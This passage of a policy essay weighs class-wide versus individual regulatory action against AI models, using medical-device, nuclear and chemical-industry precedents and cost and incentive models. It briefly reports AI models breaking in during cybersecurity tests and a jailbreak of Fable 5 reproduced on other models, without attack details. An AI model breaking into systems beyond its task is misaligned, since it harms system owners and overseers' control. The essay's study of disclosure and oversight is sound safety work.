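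The predicate advice is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* places it on a list headed "Under Construction", with no date, rather than on the A-list of the device centre's priorities for the year or the B-list of guidance it will publish if resources permit. RAPS (2025) reports that the device maker Abbott has asked the agency to withdraw the draft.

### Which loopholes would an AI rule inherit?

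Recalled predicates are the easiest problem to avoid. An AI rule can bar developers from using any reference model that regulators have reason to think unsafe, as the EU code does. It is harder to decide what to do about models that relied on the reference before anyone knew of the problem. American device law lets devices in that position stay on the market without a new comparison, while the EU code gives developers six months to find one.

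An AI rule could easily allow split predicates too. A developer might merge the weights of two models with good safety records and cite both, although the merged model could do things that neither of them did. A rule that compares models one risk at a time could also let a developer cite one model's record on cyberattacks and another's on biological weapons. Regulators could prevent both by requiring a single reference model and tests of the finished model.

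The EU code already allows old predicates, because it accepts reference models that were on sale before it existed. Congress made the same concession for medical devices in 1976, for much the same reason. The recall data suggest that age itself is not the problem. An old model that has been widely used and properly assessed may be a better reference than one released three months ago. The danger is an old model that nobody ever assessed, as with the three hips at the end of the ASR chain.

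Gradual drift would be worse for AI because the products change faster. Seven generations of surgical mesh, at four and a half years each, take about three decades. A developer that released a new version every 84 days, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, would reach seven generations in 19 months. An AI rule that copied 510(k) would have the same problem. The EU code avoids it only if regulators require every reference model to have had its own full assessment.

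The FDA publishes summaries that name a device's predicates, so outsiders could trace the chains behind the hips and meshes except where a summary was missing. The EU code excuses a sufficiently similar model from publishing even a summary of its safety report, so the public may never learn which reference model it relied on. Developers could name the reference model without revealing anything about how either model works. If a fault then turned up in the reference model, outside testers would know which other models to try first.

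## When regulators acted against a whole class of devices

A regulator that knows which products resemble a faulty one still has to decide whether to act against those nobody has examined. In 2019, French and American authorities decided this differently for breast implants, although both were responding to the same disease and mostly the same product.

### Breast implants from one maker or six

Some breast implants are textured, meaning they have a rough surface that helps the surrounding tissue hold them in place. In 2011 the FDA identified a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. As cases accumulated, most patients whose implant type was known had textured implants, and many of those were Biocell implants made by Allergan.

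In 2019, France banned a class of breast implants made up of "macrotextured" implants, which have especially rough shells, and implants coated with polyurethane foam. *Décision portant interdiction de mise sur le marché, de distribution, de publicité* (2019), issued by the French medicines and devices agency (ANSM), stopped the sale and use of listed implants from six makers, including Allergan, from 5 April 2019.

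The agency knew of 56 French cases and three confirmed deaths. Biocell made up 58% of the implants that the agency could trace in the patients' histories, so there was little direct evidence against the other five makers. The agency included them by reasoning about what causes the lymphoma. Textured implants provoke stronger tissue reactions than smooth ones, and an expert panel had agreed unanimously in 2015 that chronic inflammation could be a risk factor. Researchers had also measured the surfaces and placed the other makers' implants in the same category as Biocell. For polyurethane, the agency cited evidence that the coating was at least as rough, and data from a meeting in the Netherlands that suggested an equivalent risk.

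The regulator's own advisory panel had recommended a narrower ban in February 2019. Assemblée nationale's *Implants médicaux*, a health ministry reply to a member of parliament, quotes the panel's advice to ban Biocell but only to use greater caution with implants of equivalent texture and with polyurethane implants. Two organisations of French plastic surgeons were dismayed by the wider ban and complained that it was not based on reliable statistics, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

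The FDA acted against one maker, asking Allergan in July 2019 to recall its Biocell textured implants. Allergan (2019) announced a worldwide recall on 24 July but kept its smooth and Microcell implants on sale. Of the 573 cases of implant-associated lymphoma known worldwide, 481 involved Allergan implants. Defenders of textured implants have objected that a market leader will have the most cases. Swanson (2023), in *BIA-ALCL*, replies that the evidence against macrotextured implants includes studies that counted how many women had received them. The FDA had also compared risks, and estimated that Biocell's was about six times that of other makers' textured implants on the American market.

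The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Macrotextured implants made up less than 5% of American sales, and the FDA describes them as the type that Allergan makes. So the FDA was probably comparing Biocell mostly with less rough implants, which the French ban did not cover either. A sixfold difference from those implants does not show that the macrotextured implants from France's other makers were safer than Biocell.

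Later reports support treating Allergan as the main problem. FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* counts 1,380 cases by 30 June 2024, of which 1,182 involved Allergan implants, 75 Mentor and 29 Sientra. Only ten involved a group of other makers that includes Nagor and Polytech, two of the companies in the French ban. That low count doesn't show that their implants are safe. The FDA warns that such reports cannot establish the incidence of the disease, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows how many women have each implant.

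The evidence on polyurethane implants is still contradictory. *The Risk of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*, a meta-analysis, found odds of the disease about 18 times as high with these implants, but the estimate came from only two studies and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 186. *Unveiling the Controversy*, a literature review, suggests that polyurethane implants may carry less risk than other textured implants. Estimates differ even for Biocell implants, with two prospective studies cited by Swanson putting the risk at 1 in 2,207 and 1 in 355.

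So nobody can say with much confidence whether France needed to ban the other five makers' products. The ban was still reasonable. A separate study of each make would have taken at least eight years, the median time from a patient's last implant to diagnosis in the FDA's reports, and surgeons could meanwhile use smooth or less rough implants. The agency also limited the ban to new operations and did not advise women without symptoms to have their implants removed. Such advice would have exposed thousands of them to surgery because of a rare disease.

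### Paclitaxel and the danger of a wrong finding

Paclitaxel is a cancer drug that also slows the growth of scar tissue. Several companies put it on the balloons and stents that doctors use to open blocked leg arteries, to make the arteries less likely to narrow again. *Risk of Death Following Application of Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons and Stents* (Katsanos, Spiliopoulos and colleagues, December 2018) pooled 28 randomised trials of 12 such devices and found more deaths among the patients who had received the drug.

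| Follow-up | Trials | Patients | Deaths with paclitaxel | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28 | 4,432 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 years | 12 | 2,316 | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| 4 to 5 years | 3 | 863 | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The figures in the last row came from three trials, each of a different device. The other nine devices had no results for that long a period. There was still some reason to suspect them, because all the devices delivered the same drug and the excess of deaths grew with the dose and the time since treatment. But Katsanos and colleagues could not explain how the drug would cause the deaths.

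The FDA first wrote to doctors in January 2019. By March it had done its own preliminary analysis of three trials with 975 patients. Within five years, 20.1% of the patients treated with paclitaxel had died, compared with 13.4% of the others. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the agency urged caution about these figures but recommended other treatments for most patients. The warning covered the whole class of paclitaxel devices. They stayed on the market, and in August the FDA began working with their makers to add the risk to the labels.

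FDA withdrew the warning on 11 July 2023. Its *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices to Treat Peripheral Arterial Disease Unlikely to Increase Risk* (2023) explains that the added risk no longer appeared after the makers pooled more trials, followed patients for longer and found out what had happened to more of those who had dropped out of contact. FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons and Stents for Peripheral Arterial Disease* gives the agency's 2019 estimate, a 57% higher risk of death at five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 113%. That interval accounts for chance but not for error from unrecorded deaths.

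The largest study since then supports the reversal. Kim, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-coated vs non-drug-coated devices for femoropopliteal artery interventions*, followed 168,553 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, for a median of 4.3 years. They found no added mortality with drug-coated devices (hazard ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). But doctors chose which patients got the drug, so the groups may have differed in ways the team could not adjust for.

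*Paclitaxel-coated versus uncoated devices for infrainguinal endovascular revascularisation* (Nordanstig, James and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results from a randomized Swedish trial of 1,155 people with leg pain from narrowed arteries. Over five years, the death rate was 47% higher in the paclitaxel group (95% confidence interval 9% to 98%). Over the full follow-up, a median of 7.1 years, the difference shrank to 18% and was no longer statistically significant. The European Society of Cardiology reports that a companion trial found no difference in deaths. The FDA was probably right to lift the warning, but the question isn't fully settled.

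Interventional News' *Study finds adverse outcomes after decreased use of paclitaxel-coated devices* describes an analysis of more than 270,000 Medicare patients. After the warning, use of drug-coated balloons fell from 24.9% to 17.9% of procedures to open leg arteries from the inside by 2019, then recovered to 23.5% by 2023. Patients treated between the first alarm and the pandemic died more often than earlier patients, and the article's headline links this to the decline in use.

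That connection is doubtful. If paclitaxel has no effect on mortality, as Kim, Yeh and colleagues found, then using it less can't have caused deaths by removing a benefit. Both analyses come from largely the same research team. The number of these procedures also fell by 38% over the eight years, so the patients who still had them may have been sicker. The more likely harm from the warning was extra repeat procedures, but even that is uncertain. In the Swedish companion trial, paclitaxel reduced repeat procedures only in the first year, and the Medicare study found more repeat procedures with coated devices.

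The FDA's decision to warn about every paclitaxel-coated device on the American market was reasonable, because paclitaxel was the suspected cause of harm. Later data gave no sign that only the three devices with long follow-up were dangerous. The weakness was in the original finding, and if that was wrong, the class-wide warning applied the error to every product. A regulator should therefore check an unfavourable finding more carefully before extending it to a class than before acting on it for one product, unless waiting would be very dangerous.

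### Pelvic mesh and eleven years of delay

Acting too slowly also does harm. Surgeons have used synthetic mesh to repair pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder or womb drops towards the vagina. The predicate system let makers sell mesh for insertion through the vagina without clinical trials, and the FDA's response to the resulting complications took more than a decade.

| Date | What the FDA did |
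|---|---|
| October 2008 | Told doctors it had over 1,000 reports of complications, from nine makers |
| July 2011 | Warned that serious complications were not rare |
| January 2012 | Began ordering makers to study their products after sale |
| January 2016 | Moved mesh for this use from Class II to Class III |
| April 2019 | Ordered the two remaining makers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling it |

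The agency defined this class narrowly. It covered mesh inserted through the vagina to treat prolapse, but not mesh inserted through the abdomen or slings used for incontinence. These products can be made of similar materials, so a class based on material alone would have included products with a different balance of risk and benefit.

The 2012 study orders changed the market before the reclassification did, because most makers stopped selling the product instead of running the studies. A testing requirement can therefore drive even a safe product off the market if the tests cost more than the product earns.

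In 2008 the FDA had complaints about mesh but did not know how many women had received it, so it could not calculate a complication rate. It also lacked good comparisons with surgery that uses the patient's own tissue. It could have ordered studies then, because the law already allowed this for devices meant to stay in the body for more than a year. But the studies it ordered in 2012 had still not produced full three-year results by April 2019. If studies ordered in 2008 had taken equally long, their results would have come in about 2015, after surgeons had operated on many more women.

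The FDA could have reclassified mesh sooner. An advisory panel supported the change in September 2011, but the agency didn't propose it until 2014 or make it final until 2016, and the makers then had until July 2018 to apply for approval. The law also allowed a ban, but the FDA would have had to show deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk, which is hard to do with complaints alone. The surest remedy would have been a trial before the first sale. The FDA later concluded from three-year results that mesh had done about as well as surgery without it while adding risks of its own, such as erosion into the vagina. An earlier trial could have established that before hospitals adopted mesh.

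### Pacemakers that nobody had shown to be faulty

Courts face a similar problem when they decide who should pay. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers whose seals could degrade, draining the battery early, and implanted defibrillators with a switch that could stick. The maker had found the problems and told doctors. German health insurers then sued for the cost of replacing some patients' devices, although nobody had shown that those particular devices were faulty.

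The court decided that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. The judges reasoned that people with pacemakers depend on them to stay alive and are therefore entitled to expect a very high level of safety. A device with an abnormal chance of failing falls short of that, even if it never fails. The maker also had to pay for replacement surgery where the operation was necessary to remove the danger. For the defibrillators, the German courts had to check whether switching off the faulty function would be enough to remove it.

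The ruling applies an unfavourable finding very broadly, but its logic is sound. It treats a high enough risk of a fault as a defect in itself. Doctors could not inspect the seal inside a patient's chest, and waiting for the battery to fail could have killed the patient.

### Could a model version count as a production series?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its preamble adopts the *Boston Scientific* idea in slightly narrower terms. A court may find a product defective without proof that the product itself has a defect if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". The 2015 ruling required only a potential defect and also mentioned products in the same "group". The directive's main article on defects does not mention production series, so courts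 will have to decide how far the idea extends.

It should be easy to apply a safety finding to exact copies of a model version, because copies with the same weights and safeguards have the same faults. Pacemakers from one production line, by contrast, may differ because a seal degrades in one but not another. The dispute over a model would be about whether the behaviour is a defect, since every language model makes some mistakes.

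Related models are much harder to fit into the idea of a series. A claimant could treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one series if the fault was in their shared weights, but not if it was a gap in Fable 5's classifiers. The hospital supplier's model B has different weights from model A, so a patient harmed by B might do better to argue that A was a defective component, because the directive can also make a component's maker liable. The supplier could be liable too, because someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the new version. A rival's model D, built separately, is unlikely to belong to A's series just because it scores about as well.

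The comparison with pacemakers also applies only to products from which people can expect exceptional safety. That would probably include software that controls a pacemaker, but not a chatbot that suggests recipes. The directive provides compensation for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not for a company's lost business. Replacing a pacemaker requires an operation, which is itself an injury, whereas a hospital can replace an AI model without harming anyone. Suspicion about a series of models will therefore rarely be enough, by itself, to give a user any damage to claim for.

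The directive could still make class-wide action more burdensome for developers of sound models. It requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions by regulators when they assess a product. According to the preamble, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. But a developer whose sound model was suspended along with four faulty ones might have to explain the suspension in court years later.

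### What leaving, suspending and testing cost

The choice in all these cases depends on how likely the fault is and how much each mistake costs. Suppose that leaving a faulty model in use costs 10, suspending any model costs 3 whether or not it is faulty, and a quick, accurate test costs 1. If *p* is the chance that the model is faulty, the expected costs are:

- **Leave it in use:** 10*p*
- **Suspend it:** 3
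- **Test it first, and suspend it only if it fails:** 1 + 3*p*

In the earlier calculation with a moderately correlated fault, model B had a 60% chance of being faulty if model A was faulty and a 10% chance if A was sound. The table adds two other probabilities. The last column assumes a test that is right 90% of the time for both faulty and sound models.

| Chance of a fault | Leave | Suspend | Accurate test first | 90% reliable test first |
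|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **1.0** | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 | **1.9** | 2.3 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 3.0 | **2.8** | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.0 | **3.0** | 3.7 | 4.4 |

With an accurate test, testing first is cheapest when the chance of a fault is between about 14% and 67%. Below that range, the regulator can leave the model alone. Above it, the test is mostly a waste of money because the model will probably fail. At 60%, testing beats suspension by only 0.2, so a small flaw in the test makes suspension cheaper. A test that is 90% reliable costs 3.3 on average at that level, because it sometimes clears a faulty model. At 30%, the same test is still clearly worth running.

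A much worse test can be useless even if it is free. Suppose it never fails a sound model but misses half the faulty ones. A model with a 60% chance of a fault still has a 43% chance after passing. Leaving it in use would then lead to an average loss of 4.3, more than the loss from suspending it, so the regulator would suspend the model whatever the result.

When a test is slow, the regulator also has to decide whether to leave the model in use while it runs. Suppose the losses of 10 and 3 build up evenly over the 84 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At a 60% chance of a fault, a test that leaves the model in use is worse than suspension without a test if it takes more than about four days. If the regulator suspends the model during the test and restores it if it passes, the limit is 14 days. The EU code suggests a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, which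 would exceed both limits. Suspending the model during the test is better than leaving it in use when the chance of a fault is above 30%, and worse when it is below 30%.

This is the main reason AI regulators should copy the device cases only with care. Testing implants and paclitaxel directly meant following patients for years, so regulators had to act on reasoning about the cause or on incomplete trials. But a tester can try a known jailbreak on a dozen AI models within days. France's approach makes sense for AI when testing is slow or the fault is too rare for testers to find. For most reported bypasses, though, an order to test would produce an answer before a general suspension had achieved much.

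The best choice also depends on the size of the losses. If leaving a faulty model in use caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, because the fault could help someone make a pathogen, an accurate test would have the lowest expected loss at any chance of a fault between about 1% and 67%. Above 67%, suspending the model without a test would still be better. The loss from suspension depends on what else people can use. Suspending one model may cause a loss of 3 because its customers can switch to a rival, but suspending all five models in a class might cause a loss of 8 each because nothing comparable is left. At a 60% chance of a fault, the expected loss for each model would then be 6 if it stayed in use, 8 if it was suspended, and 5.8 if it was tested first. Both class-wide actions against devices did less harm because French surgeons still had other implants and American doctors still had uncoated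 balloons. A hospital that relied on model B would have no such fallback if its only alternatives were under the same order.

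## How each rule changes what developers do

The calculation of what suspensions and tests cost treated the chance of a fault as fixed. But developers decide how much to spend on preventing and looking for faults based partly on what they expect a regulator to do. A rule that makes good use of this year's findings could still be bad if it gives developers less reason to look for faults next year.

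### What developers gain under each rule

If a regulator judges each model on its own evidence, a developer whose model fails can retrain it and sell the result under a new name, unless new versions need approval first. A rival's failure doesn't hurt a developer and may bring it customers, so the developer has no reason to warn the rival about a weakness, though it does have a reason to tell the regulator. Such reports are useful because few outsiders are as good at finding these faults as competing developers. The regulator would have to check the reports carefully, since a competitor also gains by exaggerating.

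Under an equivalence rule, a developer gains by choosing a lenient comparison. Suppose either of two older models could serve as the reference. One scores 40 on a benchmark of cyberattack skill, and experts have tested it thoroughly. The other scores 50, and hardly anyone has examined it. A new model that scores 48 qualifies only by comparison with the second, so its developer will choose that one.

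The developer also has a reason not to look for faults in the reference model. If five of its models rely on the same reference under the EU code, a serious fault in the reference would mean more work on all five. Each additional model that relies on the reference therefore makes another test of it more useful to the public but less appealing to the developer. American device law mostly avoids this problem, because later devices stay on sale when the predicate is recalled. But the makers of those later devices then have little reason to keep track of the predicate.

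If any failure leads to action against the whole class, each developer has a reason to watch its rivals and help them. It also has a reason to hide a fault it shares with them, or to argue that its own model is different. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that its model was not different. It found eight models that could reproduce Fable 5's exploit, and five of them were its own. If the government had been suspending every model that shared the behaviour, publishing those results would have taken all five off the market, and Anthropic might well have withheld the results.

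### Four developers and one suspension

Suppose four developers each have a model with a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. Precautions cut a model's chance of failure to 5%. If the regulator suspends only the model that fails, a developer's precautions reduce its risk of suspension by 5 percentage points, whatever its rivals do.

Now suppose that any failure leads the regulator to suspend all four models. If nobody takes precautions, the chance of suspension is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. If only one developer takes them, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9³, or 30.7%. Its precautions reduce the chance by only about 3.6 percentage points, because they make no difference when a rival fails. The other three developers get the same reduction without doing anything.

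| Rivals already taking precautions | Risk of suspension without own precautions | Risk with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 30.7% | 3.6 points |
| One | 30.7% | 26.9% | 3.8 points |
| Two | 26.9% | 22.8% | 4.1 points |
| Three | 22.8% | 18.5% | 4.3 points |

Under class-wide suspension, precautions are worth more to a developer when its rivals take them too. If precautions cost as much as 4 points of suspension risk, every developer would take them under individual suspension. Under class-wide suspension, a developer would take them only if at least two rivals did, so the industry could end up with all four developers taking precautions or none. If precautions cost 4.5 points, no developer would take them under class-wide suspension, even if the other three had. All four would be better off taking them, since each would bear a total of 23 points (18.5 of risk and 4.5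 of cost) instead of 34.4, but they would need an enforceable agreement.

Class-wide suspension gives developers more reason to help each other than individual suspension does. Suppose a developer could halve a rival's chance of failure by giving up half a point to send it a list of known attacks. The developer would gain about 3.6 points under class-wide suspension and nothing under individual suspension.

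The example leaves out several things that could change these results. One is that similar models share some faults, so their failures are not independent. In the extreme case, either all four models have a fault or none does. If all four have it, a developer that quietly fixed only its own model would gain nothing under class-wide suspension, because the other three would still fail, whereas sharing the fix could keep all four in use.

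The example also assumes that every suspension costs a developer the same amount. A developer suspended alone loses customers to its rivals, while one suspended with all its rivals may keep most of them. If being suspended alone costs 10 and being suspended with all rivals costs 6, precautions are worth 0.5 to a developer under the individual rule and 0.22 under the class-wide one. Breast implant decisions in 2019 put Allergan in both situations, as it lost products alone in the United States and alongside five other makers in France.

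The example's most important omission is concealment. It assumes that everyone learns of every failure, but a developer that finds a fault in its own model can keep quiet. Under class-wide suspension, any rival that knows about the fault also has a reason to keep quiet.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, American nuclear operators faced something like a class-wide rule. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Devanney, a blogger, adds that they also shared financial risk, because under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, they in effect insured one another.

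The presidential commission on the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report from Congress's audit office, says that INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against standards stricter than the law. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some of the evaluators came from other operators.

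INPO also reviewed reports of breakdowns and mistakes at plants, and told all operators about those that could recur elsewhere. In February 1990, for example, it warned them about a type of relief valve that had caused trouble at several plants, partly because of wrongly set nozzles. Because the warning was about the valve, it was useful to any plant that had one, however different the plant was in other ways.

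INPO had no legal power over the operators and relied mainly on peer pressure. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the operators' chief executives see a ranking from best to worst in a closed session each year. But the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could punish a plant that ignored its peers. INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

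Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than 100 interviews and credits INPO with a large part in transforming the industry's safety. INPO evaluated every plant, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if members could be compared with non-members. The NRC also says it improved its oversight after the accident. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the campaign group Project on Government Oversight, disputes the NRC's claim and found that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. That is mainly a criticism of the regulator, but it is a reason not to assume that everything improved. INPO probably made plants safer, though nobody can say by how much.

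One drawback of INPO's success was that the NRC did less itself. The NRC made ten special team inspections of how plants were managed in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a possible fault because INPO had already warned the operators. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public did not learn that these faults might affect other plants.

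### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies also suffered for each other's failures. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours, and made it a condition of membership.

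The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Each company graded its own progress once a year. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. Federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. These belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each factory's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and branch of the industry.

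Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were large companies and well-known ones. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they don't claim that the programme made members worse. They report only that they found no sign it made members improve faster.

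Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study didn't measure accidents or other things the codes cover.

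A company that joined could free ride, sharing in the industry's better reputation without doing the work, as the four-developer example predicts. Nuclear operators had the same temptation, but INPO sent inspectors and the NRC could act on what they found. King and Lenox also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation had reduced competition between them. AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, so sharing what they know is likely to be harder for them than it was for nuclear operators.

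Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said that Responsible Care's old codes had been replaced and that a new security programme required outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks. Sharing the blame for a failure gives companies a reason to want their rivals to behave well, but not the power to enforce this.

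### What AI developers share

Rivalry alone does not explain Amazon's part in the suspension of Fable 5. Amazon develops its own models, but it also has a stake in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. If it did take its researchers' report to the government, it risked losing money on both the stake and the sales.

The companies' reasons for joining the project to build a shared scale for rating jailbreaks are also hard to interpret. The government had suspended none of Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's own models, but they may have joined because they feared theirs would be next. However, all three offered Fable 5 to their cloud customers, so they had already lost a product to the suspension. Anthropic had reason to want a common standard because it was the only company to have suffered from the lack of one.

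These companies already had a way to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the Forum's members had signed a voluntary agreement, dating from March 2025, to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break in, and dangerous new capabilities. Meserole (2026), who heads the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese developers were not members, and neither was xAI, whose Grok 4.5 had some of the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's July tests.

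The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* states that sharing vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks helped members make their models safer. This is the industry's own account, and outsiders can't test it as King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because no law requires developers to report how often their safeguards fail. One test would be to give outside evaluators a sample of the jailbreaks a month after they were shared and have them count how many still worked on each member's models.

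Better evidence comes from the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by its own models only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records, and no regulator had ordered the search. This is only one case, but it shows how much a developer can learn by checking its own models for a fault found in a rival's.

People outside the companies have fewer ways to pass on a finding. According to Gleave, most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's new programme, however, accepts cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may report the same jailbreak to any other developer it affects. The programme doesn't pay them, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons.

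Developers sometimes test each other's models too. AI CERTs, which sells training certificates, describes cross-testing between OpenAI and Anthropic as a rare look at how leading teams test their systems. This cross-testing resembles INPO's use of evaluators from other operators, but INPO visits every plant on a regular schedule. FAR.AI's leaderboard publicly ranks developers' safeguards without needing the developers to cooperate with each other. The accompanying minimum standard includes only defences that some developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that it is unachievable.

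A more ambitious body may follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies want to model it on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's coverage, says the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors.

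Outside testing would improve on the early Responsible Care program, in which companies graded themselves. But the plan has no equivalent of the NRC. The June suspension showed that the American government can punish a developer, but the government acted without published criteria, so developers can't be sure that meeting the new body's standards would protect them. Meta and many developers of open models are also expected to stay out of the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worry that the standards could keep competitors out of the market, and a body run by three of the largest companies would have to address that concern.

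### A duty to check

Information notices from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators about a possible problem, while its bulletins asked them to act and generally required a written reply. An AI regulator could issue something like a bulletin when a developer reports a serious fault. It would send the details to every developer with a model that might share the fault, and each would have to test its models and report the results by a deadline.

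This would make it harder for a developer to avoid looking for faults. It would work under all three rules but would matter most under an equivalence rule, where one fault in a reference model can affect many others. The regulator should repeat some of the tests itself, because a developer that doesn't want to find a fault may not try very hard.

A bulletin about a jailbreak would also give more people the instructions for using it. Developers would need to keep the details secure, and the regulator could send the smallest developers a testing program instead of the attack. Researchers could also report thousands of narrow jailbreaks, far more than the 90 or so information notices the NRC issued each year, so the regulator would have to reserve bulletins for the serious ones.

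The deadline should cover repairs too. In 1979 the NRC's inspection programme found a possible problem with the water supply system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and recommended an extra pump. The NRC gave the operator time to study alternatives. Before anyone installed the pump, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system.

### Protection for early disclosure

Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that developers need clearer legal protection before they will share more. Developers have an obvious interest in asking for this, but the problem is real. Suppose a developer would lose 3 units from a suspension, and it discovers a fault that has a 30% chance of becoming known even if it stays silent. Reporting the fault leads to a certain loss of 3, while silence leads to an average loss of 0.9. An extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed 7 before reporting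 led to the smaller loss. If prompt reporting led only to a short restriction and a loss of 1, an extra penalty of about 0.33 would be enough.

The protection should reduce the punishment without keeping a dangerous model on the market. If the fault could help someone make a pathogen, the developer should still have to withdraw the model until the fault is fixed. The protection also should not cover faults that the developer missed because it skipped its own tests. Otherwise a company could release a model carelessly and rely on an early confession to reduce its punishment.

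INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make operators less candid and more concerned with avoiding criticism. That is plausible, but an industry with something to hide would make the same argument. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notices even when INPO had privately given the same warning. The law already required operators to report significant events to the NRC, and those reports were public. AI regulators could similarly publish the nature of each fault and the models it affected, while keeping the working attack and the developer's internal discussions confidential.

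### Faster release for models that pass

If a regulator suspends a whole class, it can let each model return as soon as it passes an accurate test for the fault. In the four-developer example, suppose a sound model returns after a tenth of the full suspension. A developer's expected loss is then 12.4% of a full suspension without its own precautions and 7.6% with them. Its own precautions reduce the loss by about 4.9 points, and each rival's reduce it by about 0.4. The developer therefore has almost as much reason to make its own model safe as under individual suspension, and a small reason to help the others.

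That depends on an accurate test. The regulator should publish the type of test and the pass mark in advance but keep the questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass. It would also need enough testers to examine every suspended model at once. Otherwise the testing order would determine which companies lost the most customers.

These incentives work poorly for a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, so the developer has less to fear from a later finding and less to gain from returning the model to service early. For such a model, a regulator has to create the incentives before release, for example by allowing release only after the model passes the tests.
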